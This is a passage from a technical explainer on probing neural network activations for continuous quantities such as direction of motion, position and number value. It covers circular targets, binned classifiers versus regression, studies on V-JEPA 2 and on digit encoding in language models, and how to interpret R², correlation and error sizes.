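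Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores the length of the prediction. *STSBench* (2026), which presents a data set of recordings from neurons in the primate visual cortex, uses it to score a ridge regression from firing rates to the direction of motion in a video. The average cosine similarity on held-out videos was 0.923, against 0.051 for a shuffled control. If every error were the same size, 0.923 would correspond to an error of about 23°.

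Sine and cosine targets also suit the time of day and the time of year. An unmarked rod, however, looks the same after half a turn, so the right targets for its orientation are sin 2θ and cos 2θ. Orientation in three dimensions takes more than three numbers, because any description with three angles has a jump somewhere. Zhang and colleagues used two numbers for the orientation of a flat T-shaped block and six for a cube.

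### Places on a globe

Longitude is an angle too, so it has the same jump. Places just east and just west of the 180° meridian, which passes through Fiji, are close together but have longitudes nearly 360° apart. A degree of longitude also covers less distance away from the equator. At the equator it covers about 111 kilometres, as a degree of latitude does everywhere, and the distance shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. Training a probe on squared error in degrees therefore penalises a 10° error in longitude equally in Ecuador, where it is about 1,110 kilometres, and in Oslo, at roughly 60° north, where it is about 560.

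A three-dimensional unit vector avoids both problems by treating each place as a point on a sphere of radius 1:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)
y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)
z = sin(latitude)

The distance between two such points corresponds to a straight line through the Earth. For places 1,000 kilometres apart along the ground, this line is about 999 kilometres long, so squared error in x, y and z closely matches squared ground distance. The match is worse for very large errors, since places on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the ground but 12,700 through the middle. To convert a prediction back, the experimenter computes the longitude as atan2(y, x) and the latitude as atan2(z, √(x² + y²)), which works even if the predicted vector's length isn't exactly 1.

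The two kinds of target also test different hypotheses about the network. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted latitude and longitude, so their linear probes tested for something like a flat map. A layer could instead encode x, y and z linearly, like a globe. Longitude is not a weighted sum of x, y and z, so a linear probe for longitude would then score below 1 even if the layer encoded every location perfectly. Likewise, a linear probe for x, y and z would score below 1 if the layer encoded latitude and longitude linearly. The difference matters most for data that span the world. Within one city or a small country, the Earth's surface is nearly flat, so both kinds of target should give almost the same score.

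### Reference frames

If the camera stays still, the ball's position on the track and its distance from the camera differ only by a constant, and a probe scores the same on both. Separating them requires films in which the camera moves independently of the ball. Even then, if a layer encodes both the camera's position and the ball's distance from it linearly, a linear probe can add them and recover the ball's position on the track.

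This no longer works if the observer can turn. Let an agent in a room face in direction φ, with an object dx metres to its east and dy metres to its north. Measuring φ anticlockwise from east, the object's distance straight ahead of the agent is

dx cos φ + dy sin φ

A linear probe cannot multiply one encoded quantity by another, so it can fail to recover the distance ahead even from a layer that perfectly encodes dx, dy and the sine and cosine of φ. If the probe succeeds, the layer probably contains the result of that multiplication, or something close to it. Comparing scores in the two frames can therefore give evidence about which one the network uses.

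The designers of some networks choose the coordinate frame. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model whose memory is a map centered on the agent. When the agent moves right, the network shifts the map's contents left by the same amount, so each cell keeps the same displacement from the agent. A stationary object that is out of view therefore moves from cell to cell as the agent walks. A probe could recover the object's position relative to the agent from the cell that contains it, but would also need the agent's position to recover the object's position in the room. To follow objects that move on their own, the network keeps several copies of the map and shifts each at a different velocity.

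Two-dimensional velocity involves a similar choice between Cartesian targets, the horizontal and vertical velocities vx and vy, and polar targets, the speed r and direction θ, where vx = r cos θ and vy = r sin θ. If balls move in all directions equally often at every speed, and a layer linearly encodes only vx and vy, a linear probe for speed scores an R² of zero. This is because any weighted sum of vx and vy takes opposite values for balls moving at the same speed in opposite directions, so it averages zero at every speed and is uncorrelated with speed. An MLP could compute the speed from vx and vy.

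### Speed and direction in video encoders

This choice of coordinates is central to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the depth at which motion becomes decodable in two kinds of video encoder. The paper studies three sizes of V-JEPA 2, which was trained to predict the activations of hidden patches of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which was trained to fill in the missing pixels.

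The researchers made 392 short videos of a single ball rolling in a straight line, filmed from directly above. The ball moved in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second, and each combination had seven random starting positions. Each video had 16 frames and lasted two thirds of a second. Another 280 videos showed balls accelerating from rest at between 2 and 10 metres per second squared. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all patches and fitted linear probes, using the sine and cosine of the direction as targets for direction. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the one that did best on validation data.

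Probes could decode speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. They could decode direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, a depth that Joseph and colleagues call the "Physics Emergence Zone". In the 24-layer Large version of V-JEPA 2, the change was sharpest between layers 7 and 8, and the probe's R² for direction reached 0.97 on the averaged activations and 0.72 on single patches. Speed is plausibly available early because each V-JEPA 2 patch covers two consecutive frames, so even the first layer receives some information about motion.

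A probe can score well on direction by using position instead of motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes linear probes for distinguishing video clips from their mirror images. V-JEPA scored 98.8%, but SigLIP, an encoder for still images, scored 97.4%, because the position at the first time step was enough. Joseph and colleagues drew starting positions from the same range for every direction, so their first frames don't indicate the direction. Their last frames still do to some extent, because balls that roll right tend to end up on the right. With these speeds and starting positions, a linear probe could predict the sine and cosine of the direction from the final position alone with an R² of about 0.6.

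A linear probe given the exact vx and vy would reach an R² of only 0.80 for direction, because the same direction produces larger velocity components at higher speeds. A score of 0.97 therefore suggests that the layer contains features that vary with direction but depend little on speed. This supports the conclusion by Joseph and colleagues that the encoders separate speed from direction. Conversely, a linear probe on a layer that encoded direction perfectly but contained nothing about speed would reach an R² of 0.80 for vx. We would therefore expect Cartesian velocity to become much easier to decode at the same depth as direction, as it did.

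The results on acceleration are harder to interpret. Joseph and colleagues argue that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity, since both become decodable at the same stage. But every ball in the acceleration videos started from rest, so its speed at any moment was its acceleration multiplied by the time elapsed. A probe for the size of the acceleration could be decoding speed instead. Videos in which balls start at different speeds would separate speed from acceleration.

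There is also some doubt about how suddenly direction appears. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports a probe that classified eight directions of motion in the Large encoder with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. This doesn't strictly contradict Joseph and colleagues, because the clips were different and a classifier only has to pick one of eight options, while a regression probe has to predict two numbers accurately. Joseph and colleagues also found direction signals in early layers, but these were scattered over patches and tied to particular parts of the picture. A probe trained on one half of the frame worked well on the other half only after the transition. The transition at a third of the depth may therefore be mainly a change in how widely and uniformly the network encodes direction, rather than in whether it encodes direction at all. Natural or crowded scenes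 are also much harder than one ball on a plain floor. On CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, the pattern across layers was similar, but the plotted R² values for velocity reach only about 0.35.

To test what produces the change, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention, which moves information between patches, over short distances in the layers around the transition. Blocking it between patches close in both space and time cut the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 but barely changed accuracy at classifying still images, which fell from 33.7% to 33.1%. It also lowered a probe's accuracy at telling physically possible videos from impossible ones, from 78.3% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%.

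That ability also emerged about a third of the way through the network, but its probes used different directions in activation space from the probes for motion. The two sets of directions overlapped no more than random subspaces of the same size would. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't reuse its encoding of direction to distinguish possible from impossible events. The low overlap alone cannot establish this, because a network could use the direction of motion to compute whether an event is possible and store the result in a different subspace.

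### The circular code and attempts to steer it

To see how the encoder represents direction, Joseph and colleagues modelled the activation y of each unit (one number within a layer) as

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

A unit that fits this formula is most active at one preferred direction, atan2(β₂, β₁), and its activation falls off smoothly on either side. Around the end of the transition, most units varied strongly with direction, and their preferred directions covered the full 360°. Together, the units formed a ring that was absent in the earliest layers. The researchers found no similar ring for speed. Nerve cells in the primate visual cortex also have preferred directions of motion that cover the circle.

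The ring lies in a plane, which has two dimensions, but the network may use more to represent direction. To count them, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the activation directions it used, and fitted another to what remained, repeating this until the probes performed close to chance. Their main estimate for direction is 40 to 50 features around the transition and up to 80 near the output. An appendix lists 136 dimensions at layer 8 of the Large encoder, with two for each probe, while another run at the same layer used up the signal after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions. The true number may be lower than all of these, because a probe fitted to a few hundred videos with 1,024 activation coordinates estimates these directions imprecisely, and removing them leaves some of the signal for the next probe.

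The researchers then tried to steer direction by changing the activations. They changed only the part of the activation within the probes' subspace, solving for coordinates at which all the probes would predict a chosen angle. With a single probe, the decoded direction still missed the chosen angle by more than 80° on average, but the error fell below 0.5° when they used all the probes at layer 8.

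A stricter test in an appendix gives a weaker result. Joseph and colleagues built the steering probes from 240 videos, applied them to 103 others, and measured the result with a separate probe trained only on those 103. Before steering, this probe recovered the true direction with an average error of 4.9° and an R² of 0.99. They then steered all the videos towards 90°. The average distance from 90° fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, but stayed above 50° with one to five probes. The 11.9° figure is a better guide than a reading from the steering probes themselves, because the method chooses activations to satisfy those probes. Redundant encoding of direction could explain why steering needs so many dimensions, since changing a few copies would leave the others unchanged.

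Both tests measured success with probes. Neither checked whether V-JEPA 2's predictor, which forecasts hidden patches, would forecast a ball moving in the new direction. The experiment therefore shows that direction is spread over many dimensions that different probes can read, but not that the rest of the network uses those dimensions.

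## Sorting values into bins or predicting the number directly

A binned probe predicts which interval a value falls in, such as 30 to 40, rather than the value itself. One example is the V-JEPA 2 probe that sorted a ball's direction of motion into one of eight options. Binning turns regression into classification. This lets the probe read some encodings that a weighted sum cannot, but its training ignores the distances between values.

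### Building a binned probe

The experimenter first chooses the number of bins, K, and their edges. Ten equal-width bins divide the track into stretches of ten marks. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of training examples. If the balls are spread evenly, the two methods give the same edges. But with city populations, ten equal-width bins up to 10 million would put every city below a million in the first bin, and a probe could be right most of the time by always choosing that bin. Equal-count bins prevent this, but the top bin might then run from 500,000 to 10 million.

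She then fits a softmax classifier, which has a separate set of weights and a constant for each bin. For an activation h, it computes a score for bin k, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Here wₖ·h is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the bin that contains the true value, usually with a penalty on large weights. As with an MLP, fitting requires a search for the best weights, but the search is more dependable because every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum.

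There are two common ways to turn the probabilities back into a number. Suppose the ball is at 38, and the probe gives a probability of 0.6 to the bin from 30 to 40 and 0.4 to the one from 40 to 50. Taking the midpoint of the most likely bin gives 35. Taking the expected value, the average of the midpoints weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 45 = 39.

A binned probe can memorise training data more easily than a linear regression probe because it has more parameters. With 512 activation coordinates, ridge regression fits 513 parameters and a ten-bin classifier fits 5,130. A 100-bin classifier fits 51,300, with only about 80 of the 8,000 training films per bin.

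Plain cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. Suppose the ball is still at 38 and a second probe gives 0.6 to the correct bin and 0.4 to the bin from 90 to 100. Both probes have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin. Their expected values are 39 and 59, so their squared errors are 1 and 441.

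Soft labels restore some of the information about distance that is lost when the label is a single bin. Stewart, Bach and Berthet (2025), in *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification*, replace the single correct bin with a distribution in which a bin centred at c has a weight proportional to exp(−(c − y)²/2σ²), where y is the true value and σ sets the spread. For a ball at 39 and σ = 5, the label is 59% for the bin from 30 to 40, 39% for the bin from 40 to 50, and about 2% for the rest combined. The label's expected value is 38.9, so it preserves most of the information about where in the bin the ball is. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) describes soft bins with expected-value decoding as a common protocol for turning regression into classification.

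### The resolution limit

Even a classifier that always picks the correct bin makes errors, because it predicts the same number for every ball in the bin. The size of this error is easy to derive if the positions are spread evenly along a track of length L. An even spread over an interval of width a has a variance of a²/12, so always predicting the middle of the track gives an average squared error of L²/12. With K equal bins, each has width L/K, and predicting its midpoint gives an average squared error of (L/K)²/12. The second error is 1/K² of the first, so

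R² = 1 − 1/K²

| Bins | Highest R² | Root-mean-square error on a track of 100 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.3 |

Coarse bins therefore lower R² only slightly. The same is true when a regression probe reads a layer of separate detectors, so an R² of 0.94 could come from just four detectors, which cannot distinguish a ball at position 26 from one at position 49.

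For unevenly spread targets, the limit is one minus the ratio of the average variance within the bins to the total variance. The same formula applies to a group-mean oracle, which predicts the average of an item's true group, with countries or other groups in place of bins.

Expected-value decoding can beat the limit if the probabilities shift gradually as the ball crosses a bin. With ordinary labels and a layer that encodes position exactly, training may instead push the correct bin's probability towards 1, so that the predictions jump from one bin's midpoint to the next. Noise or a weight penalty makes the probabilities change more gradually, and soft labels are designed to do the same.

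### Reading lines and curves

A layer may encode position along a single direction, and a softmax classifier can still sort it into ordered bins. Let z be the reading along that direction, scaled so that the centre of bin k is at z = k. The classifier should pick the bin with the smallest squared distance (z − k)², or equivalently the largest value of

−(z − k)²/2 = −z²/2 + kz − k²/2

The term −z²/2 is the same for every bin, so dropping it from the logits does not change the probabilities. The remaining expression, kz − k²/2, is linear in z, as a softmax classifier requires. At z = 2.2, for example, the logits of bins 1 to 4 are 1.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 0.8, so bin 2 is the most probable. The most probable bin changes from k to k + 1 exactly halfway between their centres.

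Separate linear yes-or-no classifiers for each bin, by contrast, can pick out only the first and last bins. A classifier for "is the ball between 40 and 50?" computes az + b and outputs yes when the result is positive. Since az + b only rises or only falls along the track, the yes outputs must all lie on one side of a threshold. For the bin from 40 to 50, the most accurate choice is to output no every time, which is right 90% of the time if the ball's positions are evenly spread. An experimenter who fitted ten such classifiers might conclude that the network encodes only the ends of the track. The softmax classifier succeeds because a middle bin needs only to score higher than its neighbours, which it can do between two thresholds.

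The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. If cₖ is the average activation for bin k, the logit cₖ·h − ‖cₖ‖²/2 is largest for the bin whose average is nearest to h. The averages can lie along a line, around a circle or in any other arrangement, as long as each activation is nearer to its own bin's average than to the others.

Suppose a layer encodes the ball's position as a point on a circle, and the point makes one full turn as the ball rolls from 0 to 100. The best linear probe for position has an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61, and predicts 50 for balls at 0, 50 and 100. A softmax classifier can easily separate ten bins around the circle, so it reaches the ten-bin limit of 0.99. A higher score from bins can therefore indicate a curved encoding, but the experimenter should first check that the classifier's extra weights don't explain the difference.

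Binned probes are less useful for testing whether a layer arranges positions in order. Scrambling the order of the ten stretches of track can reveal that a linear probe relies on that order, but it doesn't change the accuracy of a softmax classifier with ordinary labels, because it only renames the bins.

### When two positions are equally likely

Suppose that the screen hides the track from mark 10 to mark 90, with a gate behind it at mark 50 that is open half the time. If the gate is open, the ball rolls through and is now at 80. If it is closed, the ball has bounced back to 20. Nothing in the film reveals which happened, so the belief is split equally between the two positions. The expected squared error of predicting g is

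½(g − 20)² + ½(g − 80)² = (g − 50)² + 900

The best prediction is 50, where the ball cannot be. Its squared error is always 900, the same as the error from predicting the average position of these balls. The R² for this moment in the films is therefore zero, even if the layer encodes the belief perfectly.

A probe with four equal-width bins can give a probability of 0.5 each to the bins from 0 to 25 and from 75 to 100, and zero to the two in between. Its cross-entropy is then ln 2 (0.69), compared with ln 4 (1.39) for equal probabilities in all four bins. Researchers use differences like this to estimate how much information a layer contains about the belief.

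The experimenter has to look at the bin probabilities themselves to see both peaks. Their expected value is 50 again, and choosing the most likely bin amounts to a coin toss between the peaks. Even with bins fine enough to give exactly 20 or 80, that choice would have an average squared error of 1,800, twice that of predicting 50.

The layer also has to encode the uncertainty in a form that the classifier can use. The logits kz − k²/2 produce only one peak, whatever the value of z. To produce two peaks, the classifier needs another component in the activation, such as a coordinate that is large when the ball's position is ambiguous. It can then give that coordinate positive weights for the outer bins.

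A probe can produce two peaks even if the network doesn't represent both possibilities. The layer might encode only that the ball reached the gate some time ago, and the probe could learn from its training targets that such balls are at 20 half the time and at 80 the other half. Its probabilities combine information from the activation with patterns learned from the targets. They can also be spread out because the probe reads the layer poorly.

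### Digits in language models

Written numbers are a useful test case because exact values matter. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three language models addition questions containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits and fitted ridge probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number. The correlation and R² were high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at every layer came within 1% of the true number. MLP probes had no clear advantage.

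These results fit together because the numbers cover a wide range. With equally many numbers of each length, knowing only how many digits a number has would give an R² of about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, close to the limit of 1 − 1/81 for nine equal bins. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe's predictions formed horizontal bands for numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 they followed the actual values much more closely. Rough magnitude still seems to affect the model's answers. In another model, Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in six consecutive layers along the probe's direction, and the answer became larger in up to 73% of cases.

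Reading one digit at a time recovers numbers much more precisely. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle and fitted linear probes for the cosine and sine of each digit's angle. They then converted the predicted angles back to digits and joined them. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, this recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Placing the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time. Most other bases did not exceed 20%, so the circular probe probably can't recover numbers in just any base an experimenter tries.

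Digits sort numbers into bins at several scales: the hundreds digit gives ten wide intervals, which the tens and units digits subdivide. Three circular probes, one for each digit, need six sets of weights to distinguish 1,000 numbers, whereas a classifier with one bin per number needs 1,000 sets. Digit probes can also learn to predict numbers held out of training, because each digit occurs in many other numbers. The classifier cannot, because it has no training examples for those numbers' bins.

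Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They asked the model to add zero to a number and reversed the part of an early activation that encoded one of the number's digits, which should add 5 to that digit, wrapping around past 9. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. An equivalent change along a linear probe's direction produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model may also encode the number in other ways.

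A classifier can also handle unseen numbers if the experimenter gives it a description of each one. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes each number from 0 to 999 by the values of a set of sine and cosine waves at that number. The probe learned to match input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model starts with for each token, to these descriptions. It was nearly perfect for most of the models and consistently beat linear regression on the number or its logarithm. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings have little wave structure although the model adds and subtracts very accurately. A poor score can therefore mean that the experimenter assumed the wrong structure for the embeddings.

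The result extends beyond input embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested wave-based probes on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy on held-out numbers was above 80% in all but two probing scenarios, and above 90% in most. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic problems, but those trained on arithmetic problems did not work well on sentences.

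Such probes can fail even when the embeddings contain a wave pattern. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and in how often each number occurs in the training text. They used softmax classifiers to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its period-10 pattern was stronger. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

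*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of regression and bins on frozen activations. The researchers gave 800 sums of three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B and fitted probes to the activations at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer. In the last few layers, a ten-way softmax classifier, an MLP classifier and a circular probe all reached about 92% accuracy. Ridge regression, with its output rounded to the nearest digit, did poorly at every layer. The activations for different digits formed a rough circle in the deeper layers, and the circular probe matched the softmax classifier's accuracy with two sets of weights instead of ten, so a curved encoding is a good explanation for most of the gap.

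The comparison is still somewhat unfair to regression, because a prediction rounds to the correct digit only if its error is below 0.5. If the ten digits are equally common and the errors are normally distributed, a regression probe with an R² of 0.95 would round to the correct digit only about 56% of the time. Sun and colleagues also fixed the ridge penalty at 0.1 and had only 560 training examples for activations of more than 2,000 numbers each, so overfitting may have lowered the linear score.

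No study appears to have made a controlled comparison between probes that sort positions or velocities into bins and probes that predict the number directly. Such a study would need to fit both probes to the same frozen activations, tune their penalties separately, and score both on the size of their errors.

### One bin for every value in Atari games

Atari games store their state in 128 bytes of memory, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the games' source code to find which bytes held positions, scores and other variables. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games. For each variable, they fitted a linear classifier with 256 bins, one for every possible value, to the 256 numbers output by a frozen image network. Each classifier had 65,792 parameters to fit on 35,000 training frames, while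 linear regression would have had 257 parameters.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a value's predictions that are correct with the share of its true occurrences that the probe finds. The averages over all games were:

| Network | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common value | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 |
| ST-DIM, trained to match patches of consecutive frames | 0.68 |
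| Network trained on the true values | 0.82 |

The untrained network's 0.44 means that much of ST-DIM's score does not depend on training. The untrained network also did better than a trained variational autoencoder, which scored 0.40. A network's score could also vary widely between variables. In Boxing, a network trained with CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.15 on the opponent's horizontal position. Anand and colleagues explain that the clock alone is nearly enough to solve CPC's training task, which is to recognise which frames belong together.

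One bin per value removes the resolution limit, but F1 counts only exact matches. If a ball is at 100, predicting 101 counts as just as wrong as predicting 200. ST-DIM's average F1 was 0.51 for the positions of small objects such as balls and 0.87 for scores, clocks and similar displays. The gap could mean that the network often fails to represent where the ball is, or only that it is often off by a pixel or two. Ridge probes on the same variables are better suited to distinguishing these cases.

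### Bins as the output of a trained network

Machine-learning engineers often replace regression with classification into bins when they train an entire network, and report better results. These results apply only partly to probes, because an entire network learns its internal features together with the output, while a probe has to use features that already exist.

Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regression as Classification*, studied one possible reason for the improvement. A small ReLU network with one input builds its prediction from lines that each bend at one point. The analysis suggests that training on squared error favours bends only where the slope of the data changes. When the network predicts bins instead, bends can occur wherever the correct bin changes, which usually gives the network more of them. In experiments on artificial data, networks trained on squared error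 sometimes got stuck with a poor fit, although deeper ones did not. This problem cannot affect ridge regression, which learns no features, but it could affect an MLP regression probe.

*Improving Deep Regression with Tightness* (2025) lists other explanations from the literature, including greater robustness to noise and better results on unbalanced data. Both could plausibly matter for probes. A few extreme targets can dominate a squared-error loss, while a bin label does not record how extreme a value is.

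*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that control robot arms by outputting movements either as continuous numbers (regression) or as one of 512 bins per coordinate. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, robots succeeded 38.8% of the time with regression and 27.1% with equal-width bins. Equal-width bins reached 49.2% with guidance, a technique that sharpens the probabilities by exaggerating the difference between predictions made with and without the robot's observations. Equal-count bins reached 49.8% without guidance. Smaller errors in the predicted movements did not consistently lead to more success, so these results do not show that bins predict numbers more accurately.

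The trained classifiers also learned which bins were neighbours. For 88% of the bins in one network and all of them in another, the bin with the most similar output weights was an adjacent one. The second network's loss treated all wrong bins alike, which shows that a classifier can learn the order of the bins from the data.

Yi and colleagues attribute the poor result of the unguided bins mainly to predicting each coordinate and time step separately, which can combine parts of incompatible movements. Binned probes have the same weakness when they predict each coordinate separately. If a ball on a table is equally likely to be at (20, 20) or (80, 80), separate probes for the two coordinates can each correctly give half the probability to 20 and half to 80. Multiplying these probabilities gives a quarter to each of four positions, including (20, 80) and (80, 20), where the ball cannot be.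 A single probe whose bins are squares of the table avoids this problem, but with ten bins per coordinate it needs 100 classes.

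## What R², correlation and error sizes show

Most studies of regression probes report R² on held-out data. If yᵢ is the true position of the ball in test film i and ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here Σ is a sum over all the test films, and ȳ is an average position. An R² of 0.9 means the probe's total squared error is a tenth of the total from predicting ȳ for every film.

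### The baseline and negative values

The average ȳ can come from the training films or from the test films. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, treat R² as a comparison between two predictive models. The simpler model ignores the inputs and always predicts the training average, because it has no access to the test targets. The widely used scikit-learn function *r2_score* instead uses the average of the targets it is scoring, and *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* defines R² the same way for brain recordings.

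Whether R² is calculated with the training average or the test average hardly matters if the experimenter splits thousands of films at random. Hawinkel and colleagues show that the training average has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the target's variance, which is about 0.01% above the variance for 8,000 training films. In a block holdout, the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a probe trains on balls between 0 and 50 and is then off by 20 marks on balls between 50 and 100. The test positions have a variance of 208 around their own average of 75, so R² with the test average is 1 − 400/208, or −0.92. The test positions' average squared distance from the training average of 25 is 2,708, so R² with the training average is 0.85. The probe does far better than guessing the training average but worse than always guessing 75, which nobody could have known to do without seeing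 the test data.

A negative R² means the probe's squared error is larger than the baseline's. This cannot happen on the training data for a least-squares probe with an intercept, because setting every weight to zero and predicting the average is always a possible fit. Held-out R² has no lower limit. Zhang's probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball in Breakout, so its squared error was 2.31 times the baseline's.

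Such a score does not show that the activations lack the target. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) splits the expected held-out error of a linear model into the variance that the best possible weights would leave unexplained and the error from estimating those weights with limited data. For least squares without a penalty, the estimation error is at least (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) times the unexplained variance, where p is the number of coordinates and n is the number of examples. If the best weights for the ball's position would reach an R² of 0.9, the expected R² with 512 coordinates is at most about 0.89 with 8,000 films and 0.31 with 600. If the best weights would reach 0.8, the expected R² with 600 films is at most about −0.38.

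The estimation error grows further when a few examples have extreme activations, because each of them strongly influences the weights. A ridge penalty reduces this error. A low score is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter refits the probe on increasing amounts of data, such as a quarter, a half and all of the training films. If the score is still rising steeply as the last films are added, the probe needs more data.

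### From R² to the size of an error

Dividing both sums in the formula by the number of test films turns them into the probe's mean squared error and the target's variance. Rearranging then gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = SD × √(1 − R²)

SD is the standard deviation of the target, which is 28.9 marks for balls spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| R² | RMSE as a share of the SD | RMSE on the track |
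|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 20.4 marks |
| 0.8 | 45% | 12.9 marks |
| 0.9 | 32% | 9.1 marks |
| 0.95 | 22% | 6.5 marks |
| 0.99 | 10% | 2.9 marks |
| 0.999 | 3% | 0.9 marks |

At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is still 32% of the target variable's standard deviation. Halving that error requires cutting 1 − R² to a quarter of its value, which means raising R² to 0.975. The same gain in R² reduces the error by a larger percentage when R² is already high. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the error by 68%, compared with only 5% for going from 0 to 0.09.

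R² also rises when the data cover a wider range, even if the errors stay the same. Suppose the probe's RMSE is always 5 marks. If the balls are spread evenly between 40 and 60, the variance of their positions is 33 and R² is 0.25. If they are spread between 0 and 100, R² is 0.97, and on a track ten times as long it would be 0.9997. Comparing R² between a data set of one city and a data set of the whole world is therefore misleading without the errors in kilometres. When Barenholtz tests probes on a continent or period left out of training, he gives the median error for each group instead of R², because a single group has too little internal variance for R² to be informative.

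### Correlation, absolute errors and ratios

Pearson's correlation r measures how closely the points in a plot of predictions against true values follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the predictions and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* (Li, 2017) points out that r is calculated without using the differences between predicted and observed values. A probe can therefore have a perfect correlation and still get every prediction wrong. The four invented probes in this table predict the positions of balls at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

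| Probe | Predictions | R² | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 70, 80, 90 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| B | 49, 50, 51, 99 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| C | 20, 40, 60, 10 | −1.45 | −0.06 | −0.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 25, 35, 65, 75 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Probe A's predictions equal half the true position plus 50. They lie on a perfect straight line, but with the wrong scale and offset. An identity separates these faults. Let k be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets, and let b be the average prediction minus the average target, also divided by the targets' standard deviation. Expanding the squared error, with the test average as the baseline, gives

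R² = r² − (k − r)² − b²

For probe A, r is 1, k is 0.5 and b² is 1.25, so R² is 1 − 0.25 − 1.25 = −0.5. The identity shows that R² cannot exceed r². The two are equal on the training data of an ordinary least-squares fit, but Tipton warns that this equality does not carry over to held-out data.

Correlation is useful for testing whether a layer contains the ball's position at all. Probe A's errors are minor for that purpose, because multiplying its predictions by 2 and subtracting 100 corrects all of them. In a block holdout, a high correlation with a negative R² often means that the probe orders the unfamiliar values correctly but places them in the wrong range. R² or an error in marks is the right measure for a claim that the probe predicts the ball's position accurately. Squaring the correlation and calling the result R² would hide errors of scale and offset, and would give a perfect score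 to a probe that reversed the whole track.

Correlations also make large differences in error look small. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to world models of a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. For one model, PLDM, the correlation was 0.955 for the agent's location and 0.745 for the block's angle, but the mean squared error was about five times as large for the angle (0.446) as for the location (0.090). Both errors are close to 1 − r², as the identity implies when the targets have a variance of 1 and the predictions have almost no error of scale or offset. r² is therefore a good substitute for R² here.

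Spearman's correlation replaces the predictions and targets with their ranks before calculating r, so it measures only whether the probe puts the balls in the right order. Probe B scores 1 even though its predictions for the balls at 20, 40 and 60 are within 2 marks of each other, so the score can't support a claim about distances. Spearman's correlation is useful when the right scale is unknown. For example, a probe for city populations has the same Spearman correlation on the raw and logarithmic scales, because taking a logarithm doesn't change the order.

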